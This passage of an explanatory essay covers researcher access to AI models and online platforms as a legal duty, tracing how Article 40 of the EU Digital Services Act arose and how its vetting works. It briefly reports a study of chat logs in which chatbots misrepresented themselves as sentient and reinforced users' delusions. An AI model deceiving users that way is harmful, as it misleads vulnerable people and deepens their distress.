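# Researcher access to AI models as a legal duty, and the precedent of the EU Digital Services Act

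## What it means to give outside researchers access

Researcher access is the ability of people outside a technology company to study its products using material or tools that the company controls. For the largest AI models, access depends mostly on the companies' consent. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, gives approved researchers a right to data from the biggest search engines and online platforms, including social media. The EU's AI Act, adopted two years later, contains no equivalent right.

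How many people show signs of delusion while talking to ChatGPT, and how does the chatbot answer them? OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, can attempt a count because it holds the conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15%, including some of the same users, had conversations containing explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than a billion people now use ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 rates still held, the two groups would number about 700,000 and 1.5 million people.

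OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially. One reason they might is that even small error rates can distort estimates of rare events. Suppose that 700 users in a million are in trouble, and that an automated detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 630 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so the measured rate would be more than double the real one. (These error rates are invented.) Anyone checking the company's figure therefore needs to see how the detector performs on real conversations, which only OpenAI has.

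Outside researchers have had to work with the data they could collect themselves. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) advertised for volunteers from September 2025 to January 2026 and obtained further logs through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. They ended up with usable logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages, and could describe in detail what happened in them. For example, chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. But with only 19 people, all of them in the sample because something had gone wrong, the researchers could not estimate rates for all users or make comparisons with similar users who came to no harm. They asked companies to share anonymised records of harmful episodes with independent researchers, including borderline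 cases and worrying patterns of use that ended without reported harm.

### Who pays and who chooses the question

OpenAI's count and the study of 19 users differ in their data and in who was in charge. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits of algorithms by who is in charge. It defines an audit as an empirical study that compares a system's behaviour with what people expect of it, as part of holding someone to account.

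In a first-party audit, the company that built the system examines it, pays for the work and chooses the question. OpenAI's figures are first-party, even though more than 170 clinicians helped with the underlying work, because OpenAI designed the project. In a second-party audit, the company hires a contractor, such as a consulting firm, which is somewhat independent but has a reason to keep its client happy. In a third-party audit, people who have no contract with the developer get their funding elsewhere and decide for themselves what to investigate.

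Hartmann and colleagues give examples of why it matters who pays an auditor and who chooses the question. Their example for payment is Wirecard, a German payments company whose hired auditors examined it several times without exposing its fraud, which investigative journalists uncovered. Their example for the choice of question is Gender Shades, an outside audit of commercial face-analysis software. The US standards institute NIST was already testing face recognition regularly but had not measured differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades measured them, and several of the tools later worked better for black women.

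Real cases can be hard to classify. Moore and colleagues disclose computing credits from OpenAI and Google, and a gift from OpenAI. But they recruited their own participants and published findings unfavorable to chatbot makers, so their study still looks like third-party work, though readers should know about the support. An academic audit of hiring software from pymetrics, done with the company's cooperation, is a more doubtful case. Critics claimed that pymetrics had funded the auditors and that this had narrowed the audit's scope. If so, Hartmann and colleagues write, the audit was not independent at all.

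A third-party researcher is someone whom the company under study neither employs nor hires. An external evaluator is an outside body that tests a model by arrangement with its developer or a regulator. That arrangement determines what the evaluator may examine and for how long, however expert or sincere the evaluator may be. Hartmann and colleagues also count regulators as third parties, though a regulator's legal powers put it in a stronger position than an academic researcher.

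### What a company can open

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines access broadly, as the ability to interact with AI systems, including their internals, and to obtain relevant data and information without unacceptable harm to privacy. This includes several kinds of material, which would help with different parts of the question about delusions.

| Material | What it is | What a researcher could do with it |
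|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A model's replies to the researcher's own inputs | Test how the chatbot answers a scripted user who voices a delusion |
| Usage logs | Records of real conversations and of how people use the service | Count such conversations and follow them over weeks |
| Documentation | Internal test results, descriptions of safeguards, records of changes | Learn how the company defines and detects a delusional conversation |
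| Training data | The text and human ratings from which the model learned | Look for ratings that rewarded agreement with the user |
| Internal computations | The numbers a model produces between reading an input and writing a reply | Look for patterns that precede a reply endorsing a delusion |
| Weights | The numbers, set during training, that govern those computations | Retrain a copy of the model and see whether its behaviour changes |

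Documentation is the easiest of these to hand over but the hardest to trust by itself. Researchers who audited an algorithm used by Austria's employment service had only documents, and Hartmann and colleagues observe that an auditor in that position cannot verify that the documents are accurate. Usage logs are harder to share because they contain people's private information. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their 19 sets of logs but still decided not to release them in full.

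Two terms describe how deeply a researcher can examine the model itself. **Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. Anyone with a ChatGPT account has it in a weak form. A developer can strengthen it considerably without revealing anything internal, for instance by switching off safety filters or supplying a version of the model that does not refuse requests. **White-box access** is the ability to inspect a model's weights and internal computations. The definition in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes the ability to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

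Researchers can have white-box access to a model without receiving a copy of it. Under what specialists call structured access, the weights stay on the company's computers and the researcher runs permitted analyses through an interface. The fear of stolen weights is therefore a much weaker objection to a legal duty to provide structured access than to a duty to hand over copies.

"Grey-box" access is a less useful term, because people use it for different things. Charnock and colleagues use it to mean a partial view of a model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, uses it to mean logs, standing instructions and records of a system's actions, without the model's internals. A researcher promised grey-box access could receive either, so it is safer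 to name the material to be shared.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to examine it. The evaluator Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other outside assessments have lasted more than twenty working days.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box, grey-box and white-box access as levels that each include the one before, but places logs, training data, source code and documentation in a separate class called "outside-the-box" access. The separation is sensible because experiments on a model and records of its use provide different evidence. A researcher would need ChatGPT's logs to count how many users had become delusional, and would need the model itself to rerun a conversation with one detail changed and find out what had set the delusion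 off. Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download give white-box access to the model but no information about its users.

A law might require a company to give researchers data about a service, including who uses it, what they see, what the company changed and what happened next. It might also require access to a model, at any depth. Existing EU law treats these two kinds of access very differently.

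### Permission, protection and right

Researchers can also stand in different legal positions towards the company, whatever the material.

Outside researchers most commonly get access with the company's permission. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), for example, describes work the company did with the MIT Media Lab, a university research centre. Academics can learn a good deal this way, but the company can choose its partners, decline questions it dislikes and end the arrangement. Hartmann and colleagues recount how social media researchers faced this risk when Twitter and Reddit raised the price of the data interfaces that outside studies relied on. For advanced AI systems, *Frontier AI Auditing* describes third-party access as dependent on the developer's discretion and often limited to black-box queries.

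Protecting researchers is different from giving them material to study. Terms of service commonly forbid techniques that outside researchers use, such as collecting pages automatically or running test accounts that pose as ordinary users. When the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch tried to study Instagram's algorithm with data that volunteers had donated, Facebook, Instagram's owner, accused it of breaking the terms. A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith researchers will not face lawsuits or lose their accounts over such work. Even a perfect safe harbour would have left Moore and colleagues with the same 19 sets of logs, though they could have tested chatbots as aggressively as they liked.

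A right to access puts a duty on the company. A researcher who meets the conditions can demand the material, and a public authority can act if the company withholds it. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), from the European Commission's research service, explains that research on platforms' risks to society had relied on voluntary initiatives until the Digital Services Act made giving access a legal obligation. The right is in Article 40 of the Act, and researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data.

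The conditions address concerns about who funds the research by requiring researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to disclose their funding. A right to certain data does not by itself protect someone who tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules and publishes the result, so a researcher may well need that right for one part of a project and a safe harbour for another.

### The two European laws

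The EU's legislators signed the Digital Services Act on 19 October 2022, and it entered into force on 16 November, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022). Its stated aim is a "safe, predictable and trusted online environment" that protects fundamental rights and leaves room for innovation, as quoted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). The Act governs intermediary services, such as social networks and marketplaces, which carry or organise other people's content. The heaviest duties fall on platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox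 under Digital Services Act*. The designation covers ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, consider the position of its ordinary chat function unsettled.

The AI Act is a law about products. It was signed on 13 June 2024, according to European Sources Online, and entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, restates its purpose as improving the internal market and promoting trustworthy AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Article 1 of the Act, as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, covers placing AI systems and general-purpose AI models on the market. General-purpose models are those that can perform many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots.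 The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to *General about the AI Act* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Both laws use the term "systemic risk" but define it differently. In the Digital Services Act it includes serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of delusions among users would fit. The researcher could then demand "data". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the detailed rules, gives examples such as what individual users saw and how they reacted, the results of tests on new features, and records of content moderation. The list is open-ended and the Commission expects it to evolve, but it does not mention model weights. Under Article 40(3), quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, regulators can require a company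 to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, but that paragraph gives researchers no such power.

The AI Act does regulate models, but Hartmann and colleagues found no counterpart in it to Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. They called the omission surprising because the AI Act encourages researchers' access to high-quality datasets for developing and assessing high-risk AI systems.

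## From voluntary platform data to a legal right, 2018 to 2022

During the 2010s, most academics who collected social media data in bulk did so through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data from another. Platforms built these interfaces mainly for app developers and other businesses, and research was an incidental benefit, as Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues explain in *Post-Post-API Age* (2025). They call the years from about 2010 a "golden age" because Twitter and other platforms let researchers collect many kinds of data with few restrictions.

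Researchers built their own tools on top of the interfaces. Researchers at the University of Amsterdam wrote Netvizz, which collected data from public Facebook pages, and a similar program for Twitter. An Australian project followed the public activity of all 3.7 million Australian Twitter accounts. Bruns's *After the ‘APIcalypse’* describes this growth and an early warning in 2011, when Twitter forced the closure of TwapperKeeper, a popular service that gathered tweets on request and published the resulting datasets.

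### Cambridge Analytica and the closing of the interfaces

On 17 March 2018 the *Guardian* reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained Facebook data through a personality-test app. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, had developed the app, which gathered information from up to 87 million people. He maintains that he developed it for the consultancy and not as a scholar. Facebook acknowledged that he had collected the data through the proper channels for developers, but held that he had done wrong by passing them on.

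Within three weeks, on 4 April, Facebook closed Instagram's public interface, almost four months ahead of schedule, and cut back the Facebook interfaces for events, groups and pages. Netvizz then failed a new review, and Facebook did not explain why. In July Twitter began to demand detailed descriptions of how developers would use its data, and its policies restricted research on subjects such as political beliefs, race and religion.

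Facebook had a real privacy problem, and an academic had been part of it. Bruns, who writes openly as an advocate for researchers, objects that a rogue company could still buy data from resellers or copy it from web pages without permission, so the restrictions hindered public-interest research more than abuse. He is persuasive about the effects, especially for public pages, whose posts people could read anyway. The platforms' motives are harder to establish, and Bruns himself writes at one point that they undermined research "by accident or design".

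Twitter ended free access to its data interface in 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk. Mimizuka and colleagues report prices from $100 a month for 10,000 tweets to $5,000 a month for a million. At the higher rate, collecting ten million tweets would take ten months and cost $50,000. A survey of 168 research groups, described on Bruns's website snurb.info, found that about 60% of projects had stalled, ended or moved to other platforms. Reddit imposed similar restrictions. One reason platforms restricted access was that users' posts had become valuable as training data for large language models.

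In 2024 Meta, Facebook's parent company, also closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* had already accused the company of weakening it. These closures came too late to explain why the EU included a right of access in a law it adopted in 2022, but legislators could by then consider the 2018 cuts and what had happened to the scheme Facebook offered in place of open interfaces.

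### Social Science One

That scheme was Social Science One, which the political scientist Gary King of Harvard and the law professor Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up in 2018. In their view, independent researchers had inadequate data, and academics who worked inside a company had the data but needed its approval to publish. Under their plan, Facebook would supply data but have no veto over publication, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, would organise peer review.

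Scholars had less freedom to choose their questions. King and Persily advised them to seek questions that would either help the company make decisions or be "orthogonal to company interests". The first call for proposals excluded investigations of internal corporate policies, decisions and product development. After peer review and an ethics and privacy review, the two co-chairs made the final selection, partly based on confidential information, such as knowledge of pending lawsuits. Bruns objected that rejected applicants could not see those reasons or appeal. Even if the scheme had worked as planned, scholars could not have used it to investigate why Facebook had changed its news feed.

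The first dataset was supposed to cover web links that people shared on Facebook. In August 2019, *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019) reported the funders' complaint that the 83 selected scholars had received only part of the promised data and that some could not complete their research. The funders attributed the failure to technical and legal difficulties that all parties had underestimated, and gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver.

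Facebook missed the deadline. The Hewlett Foundation and its fellow funders declined to extend their support, and Drinkwater, a director at the Omidyar Network, wrote that the network had withheld $1.35 million in conditional funding. On 11 December the co-chairs and European advisers of Social Science One called the situation "untenable" in a joint statement. They asked Facebook, Google and Twitter to set out in writing any legal barriers to sharing data, including any the companies saw in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. They also asked public authorities to help create secure spaces for analysing sensitive data, and to arrange independent checks that platforms' data were accurate and complete.

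The request for checks proved justified. Facebook eventually supplied the larger dataset, but in September 2021 it announced that it had accidentally left out US users with no detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis with corrected data in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, and the estimated share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%.

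So the error had made Facebook look worse, which makes a cover-up unlikely. It also did not overturn the team's main finding. The dataset covered only links with at least 100 public shares, and fake news was more likely to pass that threshold, so even the corrected figure was about three times the 2.5% in a more representative sample. Researchers knew about the threshold and could correct for it, but they could not correct for the missing users until Facebook told them.

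### The 2020 election studies

Facebook's next collaboration was a more ambitious study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University chose 15 other academics to work on it with researchers employed by the company. This time the academics could run experiments on the platforms. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and participants consented to the use of their individual data.

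*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. One experiment replaced the ranking algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. On Facebook, this raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by over two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. A second experiment removed reshared posts, and a third cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the three detectably changed polarisation over about three months. The academics acknowledged that a longer intervention might have had more effect, and that findings from an unusually heated American election might not apply to other times and places.

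In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the first four papers as further evidence that key features of Meta's platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. He stressed that the outside academics took no money from Meta, had "full operational and intellectual independence", and could publish unfavourable findings.

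The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who sat in on about 350 online meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He published his assessment in *Science* in 2023 and discussed it with the journalist Justin Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023). Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he thought the partnership was a poor model for future research because the academics had "independence by permission".

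He explained that the academics refused payment to protect their independence, but Meta normally gave raw data on individual users only to people it employed. The academics therefore had to check code and watch Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test.

The researchers also had to ask exactly the right question. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that Meta had refused. After *Science* accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that providing network data would have been possible, and that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. He was also unsure why Meta had steered the team towards finishing the experiments first. Meta's researchers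 expected the experiments to show small effects, which would suit the company, but experiments were also the quickest studies to analyse.

Wagner and the editors of *Science* thought Clegg's statement went beyond the evidence. Wagner said no serious scholar had claimed that social media was the sole cause of polarisation.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, published a year later, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raised a more technical problem with the newest-first experiment, which used Facebook's ordinary algorithmic feed as its control. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the feed's ranking algorithm around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. The control had therefore changed while the experiment was running, and Andrew Guess and colleagues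 did not report this in their paper on the experiment.

Guess's team found that the algorithmic feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% from election day, 3 November. That decline overlapped with 51 of the 91 days of Guess's experiment.

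In a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share in the newest-first feed is set at 100, the share in the algorithmic feed is about 59. If the emergency measures had lowered the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 under the usual algorithm. That is 22% below the newest-first feed, roughly half the reduction the paper reported. The correction could well be smaller, because the measures did not cover the whole experiment and the two teams counted untrustworthy content differently. It could also be larger if a surge of election rumours hid part of the measures' effect.

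The implications for polarisation are less certain. The experiment compared a newest-first feed with an unusually cautious version of Facebook's algorithm and found no difference in polarisation. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the everyday algorithm is more polarising than the cautious one, but if it is, an experiment of this kind could miss the effect.

Guess and colleagues had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. That general caveat was fair, but readers could not have learned from it that the system had changed during the study. *Science* published an editorial adding context to the paper, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report excerpted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

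The argument then widened to the partnership as a whole. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, rejected other scholars' charge that the project had given industry partners "control over the coding of variables" or served to absolve platforms of blame. Both had worked on the Meta studies, and they agreed with their critics that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argued that academics who rely on a platform's own categories make their findings hard to replicate, and repeated the objection to the undisclosed emergency measures.

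The critics have a point about the research's reliance on Meta's categories. The experiment on like-minded sources, for example, used Facebook's internal software to classify users as liberal or conservative. But using a company's classifier is different from letting the company decide the findings, and Wagner's account gives little support to the claim that Meta decided them. His account and Bagchi's critique are broadly compatible. The academics controlled their analysis and interpretation, but Meta controlled the system they were studying and much of what they could know about it.

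Bagchi and colleagues used the Facebook links dataset, which Social Science One had waited a long time to get, to find the drop. Voluntarily shared data had helped outsiders discover a problem with another voluntary project. However, Facebook has not updated that dataset since 2022, and Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* notes that no similar partnership studied the 2024 election.

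### AlgorithmWatch and the threat of legal action

Researchers could also bypass the companies by asking users to donate records of what they saw. AlgorithmWatch says it began studying Instagram this way on 3 March 2020, using a browser add-on that copied posts from volunteers' feeds into a database. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that more than 1,500 people downloaded the add-on. AlgorithmWatch concluded from the data that Instagram favoured right-wing content and pictures showing bare skin.

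Facebook accused AlgorithmWatch of breaking Instagram's terms of service and, by the group's account, warned of "more formal engagement" if the matter was not resolved. The group took this as a veiled threat of a lawsuit and ended the project on 13 July 2021. Facebook denied making a threat. A spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had repeatedly looked for ways to continue the project without violating users' privacy.

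The privacy concern had some basis, since a volunteer's feed contains posts by other people who never agreed to take part. "More formal engagement" did not necessarily mean a lawsuit, but a small non-profit could not safely carry on and find out, because even a successful defence in court might have ruined it. In early August Facebook also shut down New York University's Ad Observatory, which used donated data to study political advertising. AlgorithmWatch published its story within days and appealed to European lawmakers, who were then negotiating the Digital Services Act.

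### From draft Article 31 to Article 40

The European Commission had proposed the Act in December 2020, a year after the Social Science One statement. Article 31 of its draft already contained the central mechanism, which let a regulator order a very large platform to give data to vetted researchers studying systemic risks, as the Act defines them. To qualify, researchers had to be affiliated with academic institutions, independent of commercial interests, expert in the subject and able to keep the data secure.

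AlgorithmWatch itself would have struggled to qualify. In an open letter to the European Parliament and the member states' governments, 35 organisations, including the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and 6,126 individuals asked legislators to admit civil society groups and journalists too, and to ensure that platforms could not use their terms of service against researchers. By 2021, researchers who had disagreed about working with Facebook all wanted a law. The letter's first signatories included Claes de Vreese and Rebekah Tromble, who had advised Social Science One, and Axel Bruns, who had attacked it.

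The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both had to agree to the text. In November 2021 the Council adopted a position that extended the heaviest duties to very large search engines. In January 2022 Parliament's position opened the vetted route to non-profit bodies as well as academics. Negotiators reached a deal in April 2022, and draft Article 31 became Article 40.

The campaigners got part of what they wanted on who qualifies. The final text allows vetting for members of research organisations, which need not be universities. It also adds a separate duty, missing from the Commission's draft, for platforms to let researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, study publicly accessible data. Netvizz and CrowdTangle had supplied this kind of data, and researchers can request it without first going through a regulator. However, Article 40 does not mention journalists,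 and it contains no express safe harbour for people who break a platform's terms of service.

In its disputes with researchers, Facebook objected most often on privacy grounds. A statutory duty to share data partly answers that objection, because the GDPR allows companies to process personal data when the law requires them to. Researchers could still misuse or leak the data, which is why the vetting conditions include data security.

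Trade secrets were the other sensitive matter. The Commission's draft let a platform ask the regulator to amend a request if disclosure would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, "in particular trade secrets". The final Act kept this exception. The regulator decides whether to amend a request, so a company cannot reject one simply by calling the data secret. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, adds that companies' commercial interests should not lead to a refusal of data necessary for the research.

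In *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Pierri, Araujo and colleagues (2025) recount meetings after the Act had passed in which representatives of some platforms were reluctant to share data directly. One suggestion was that researchers state their hypotheses and let the platforms test them, which would give outsiders even less control than they had in the 2020 election project.

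American legislators considered a similar right. In December 2021 Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar announced the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which drew on a proposal by Persily, a co-founder of Social Science One. Researchers would have applied to the National Science Foundation, a federal funding agency, and platforms would have had to supply data for the projects it approved. Senators reintroduced the bill in 2023, but it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

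## How Article 40 of the Digital Services Act works

Article 40 became law in 2022, but researchers had to wait three years before they could apply for non-public data. Legislators had left the practical rules to a delegated act, the EU's term for detailed rules that an existing law empowers the Commission to make. The Commission adopted this one on 2 July 2025. The Parliament and the Council then had three months to scrutinise it (European Commission, *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act*, 2025). The act entered into force on 29 October 2025, and the European Board for Digital Services, through which the national regulators coordinate, announced that the regulators would now start assessing applications.

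Suppose a team at a Dutch university suspects that a video platform's recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next, soon shows teenagers who watch one dieting video a stream of videos about extreme weight loss. The platform, which has its EU headquarters in Dublin, says it has changed the system to prevent this.

### Three routes to a platform's data

Regulators have the broadest access. Under Article 40(1), a very large platform or search engine must give them the data they need to check whether it is obeying the Act. These regulators are the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, or national regulator, of the country where the company has its EU base. For the video platform, the national regulator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. A recital in the adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, mentions data on the testing of recommender systems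 and, where appropriate, training data and the algorithms themselves. Under Article 40(3), the company must also explain how its algorithms work. In the final wording, reproduced in *Art. 40 DSA* by the law firm Hannes Snellman, this duty covers search engines as well as platforms.

Officials may use what they receive only to monitor and assess compliance, so they cannot collect viewing histories this way and pass them to the Dutch team. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but they would work on the Commission's questions.

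Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts and the number of people who shared them. Companies must provide this data without undue delay, and in real time where that is technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the company and do not need to belong to a research organisation. The Dutch team could use this route to count weight-loss videos and their likes, but not to find out which teenagers the system had shown the videos to.

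If a company rejects a researcher's request, the researcher can complain to a coordinator or to the Commission. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that the Commission looks for signs of a systemic infringement and will not give an opinion on individual cases. A well-founded complaint may therefore help later researchers more than the person who made it.

To get non-public data, the team must apply under Article 40(4). A coordinator vets the researchers and, if it approves them, sends the platform a reasoned request, a formal order to give them specified data. In the delegated act, the European Commission gives examples of such data, including users' networks of contacts, advertising prices and the data a platform uses to personalise recommendations. Researchers may also request public data by this route, but they must explain why they cannot get adequate data elsewhere.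 In *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, van de Kerkhof (2025) points out that this could force applicants to test the quality of a platform's existing research tools before they can begin their own project.

### The seven conditions for vetting

Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, and every member of a team has to meet them.

| Condition | What applicants must show | What it keeps out |
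|---|---|---|
| (a) Affiliation | A legal tie to a research organisation, such as an employment contract | Freelance researchers and journalists without such a tie |
| (b) Independence | Freedom from commercial interests | Corporate research departments, and anyone who discloses a conflict but still has it |
| (c) Funding | Who is paying, how much and for how long | Projects with undisclosed backers |
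| (d) Security | Legal, technical and organisational protection suited to the data | Teams that cannot keep the data safe, however good their question |
| (e) Necessity and proportionality | Why the project needs these data for this period | Open-ended requests to look around |
| (f) Purpose | A plan to study systemic risks in the EU or the platform's measures against them | Market research, product development and risks that arise only outside the EU |
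| (g) Publication | A commitment to publish results free of charge within a reasonable time | Confidential studies for clients |

Researchers who want only public data must meet conditions (b) to (e) and use the data solely to study systemic risks in the EU. They do not have to promise to make their results available free of charge.

Under the affiliation rule, research organisations can include civil society groups that do scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission, so AlgorithmWatch could plausibly qualify. A reporter at a commercial newspaper would be eligible only as a member of a qualifying organisation.

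It is harder to say who counts as independent. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a set of answers for applicants, disclosing a commercial interest is not enough. The document also mentions researchers who previously received money from a platform, but gives no rule for them. The delegated act calls for a declaration of independence from commercial interests "relevant to the specific project", which suggests that an old grant for unrelated work would not necessarily disqualify a researcher. A team with free computing credits from the company it wants to study, like the researchers who analysed 19 people's chatbot logs, could not be sure in advance whether it would count as independent.

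Security may be the most expensive condition to meet. A large university has lawyers, data protection officers and secure servers, and can supply a letter promising the team access to them. A small non-profit might have to pay for all this before it knows whether it will receive any data.

### The risks a project must address

A vetted project has to concern "systemic risks" in the sense of the Digital Services Act. Article 34(1) lists four groups, which the platforms must also assess for themselves every year:

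- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including human dignity, private life, data protection, freedom of expression, media pluralism, non-discrimination, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health and the protection of minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being.

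The risk must come from the design or functioning of the service, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. The Dutch team's question fits easily into the last group, and the team could also cite children's rights.

The research centre CMPF notes that the Digital Services Act, unlike the AI Act, gives no general definition of "systemic risk". *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) treats the four groups of risks as a minimum. Van de Kerkhof worries that access will therefore depend on how the coordinator in the platform's home country understands the term. That is a fair concern about borderline projects, but the list is so broad that a researcher could connect most serious social questions to it. I expect the other requirements, that the risk arise in the EU and that the data be necessary, to exclude more projects.

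The team's second question, whether the platform's fix worked, comes under Article 35, which requires platforms to reduce the risks they find and lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one way to do it. Article 40(4) joins the study of risks and the assessment of countermeasures with "and", which could mean that every project must do both. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency reads it as "and/or", so the team could pursue either question alone.

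### Data catalogues

Applicants must describe the data they want, but often only the company running the platform knows what data it has. The delegated act therefore requires each company to publish a data catalogue that describes the available data and their structure and suggests how researchers might access them. The catalogue should cover data on the risks that the company has identified in its own assessments. This leaves a gap where the catalogue is most needed, because a company that has overlooked a risk has little reason to list the data that would reveal it.

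Researchers may ask for data that are not in the catalogue, but Van de Kerkhof points out that they may not know what other data a platform has. If the platform replies that it does not have the requested data, he argues, neither the researcher nor the coordinator has much opportunity to check. He is right about the researcher, but the coordinator can demand further information and require the platform to substantiate its answer.

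What counts as data is also somewhat unclear. Van de Kerkhof is unsure whether researchers can request internal policy documents or inferred data, such as a platform's guess that a user is interested in dieting. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues include internal documentation among the things vetted researchers can request, and Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request any type of data if they meet the conditions. Inferred interests seem safely covered where the platform uses them to personalise recommendations, because the delegated act gives such data as an example, but it is less certain that a strategy memo would be covered.

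Suppose the catalogue lists viewing histories and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform gives different versions of a feature to different groups of users. The team requests six months of recommendations and viewing times for 50,000 teenage accounts in the EU, along with the results of the A/B test of the platform's fix. It also requests the scores the system used to rank each video, which the catalogue doesn't list.

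### From application to reasoned request

The team applies through the Commission's DSA data access portal. It requests vetted status and the data at the same time, since the status covers only one project. To compare two platforms, it would have to submit two applications.

A Dutch research team can apply directly to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, or to the Dutch one. The Dutch coordinator would make a first assessment and forward the application to Coimisiún na Meán for the final decision. Coimisiún na Meán is the home regulator of Meta, X, TikTok and Google, according to *Time To Deliver* (Seiling, Ohme and colleagues, 2025). It expects many applications, so its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* encourages researchers in the EU to apply through the coordinator in their own country. Coimisiún na Meán accepts documents only in English or Irish.

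The coordinator checks the seven conditions and may consult data protection authorities or independent experts. It has 80 working days from submission to issue a reasoned request or tell the team why it cannot. The delegated act sets no separate limit for the Dutch coordinator's first assessment, though the European Board for Digital Services has endorsed operational deadlines for the steps in between. In justified cases the Irish coordinator can take longer if it gives reasons and a new date, and the delegated act does not cap the extension.

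A reasoned request specifies what the platform must provide, the conditions of access, and when access must begin and end. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal that lists the research topic, the platform, a description of the data and the conditions of access. Later applicants can use these overviews to learn what data a platform holds, including data missing from its catalogue.

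### When the platform objects

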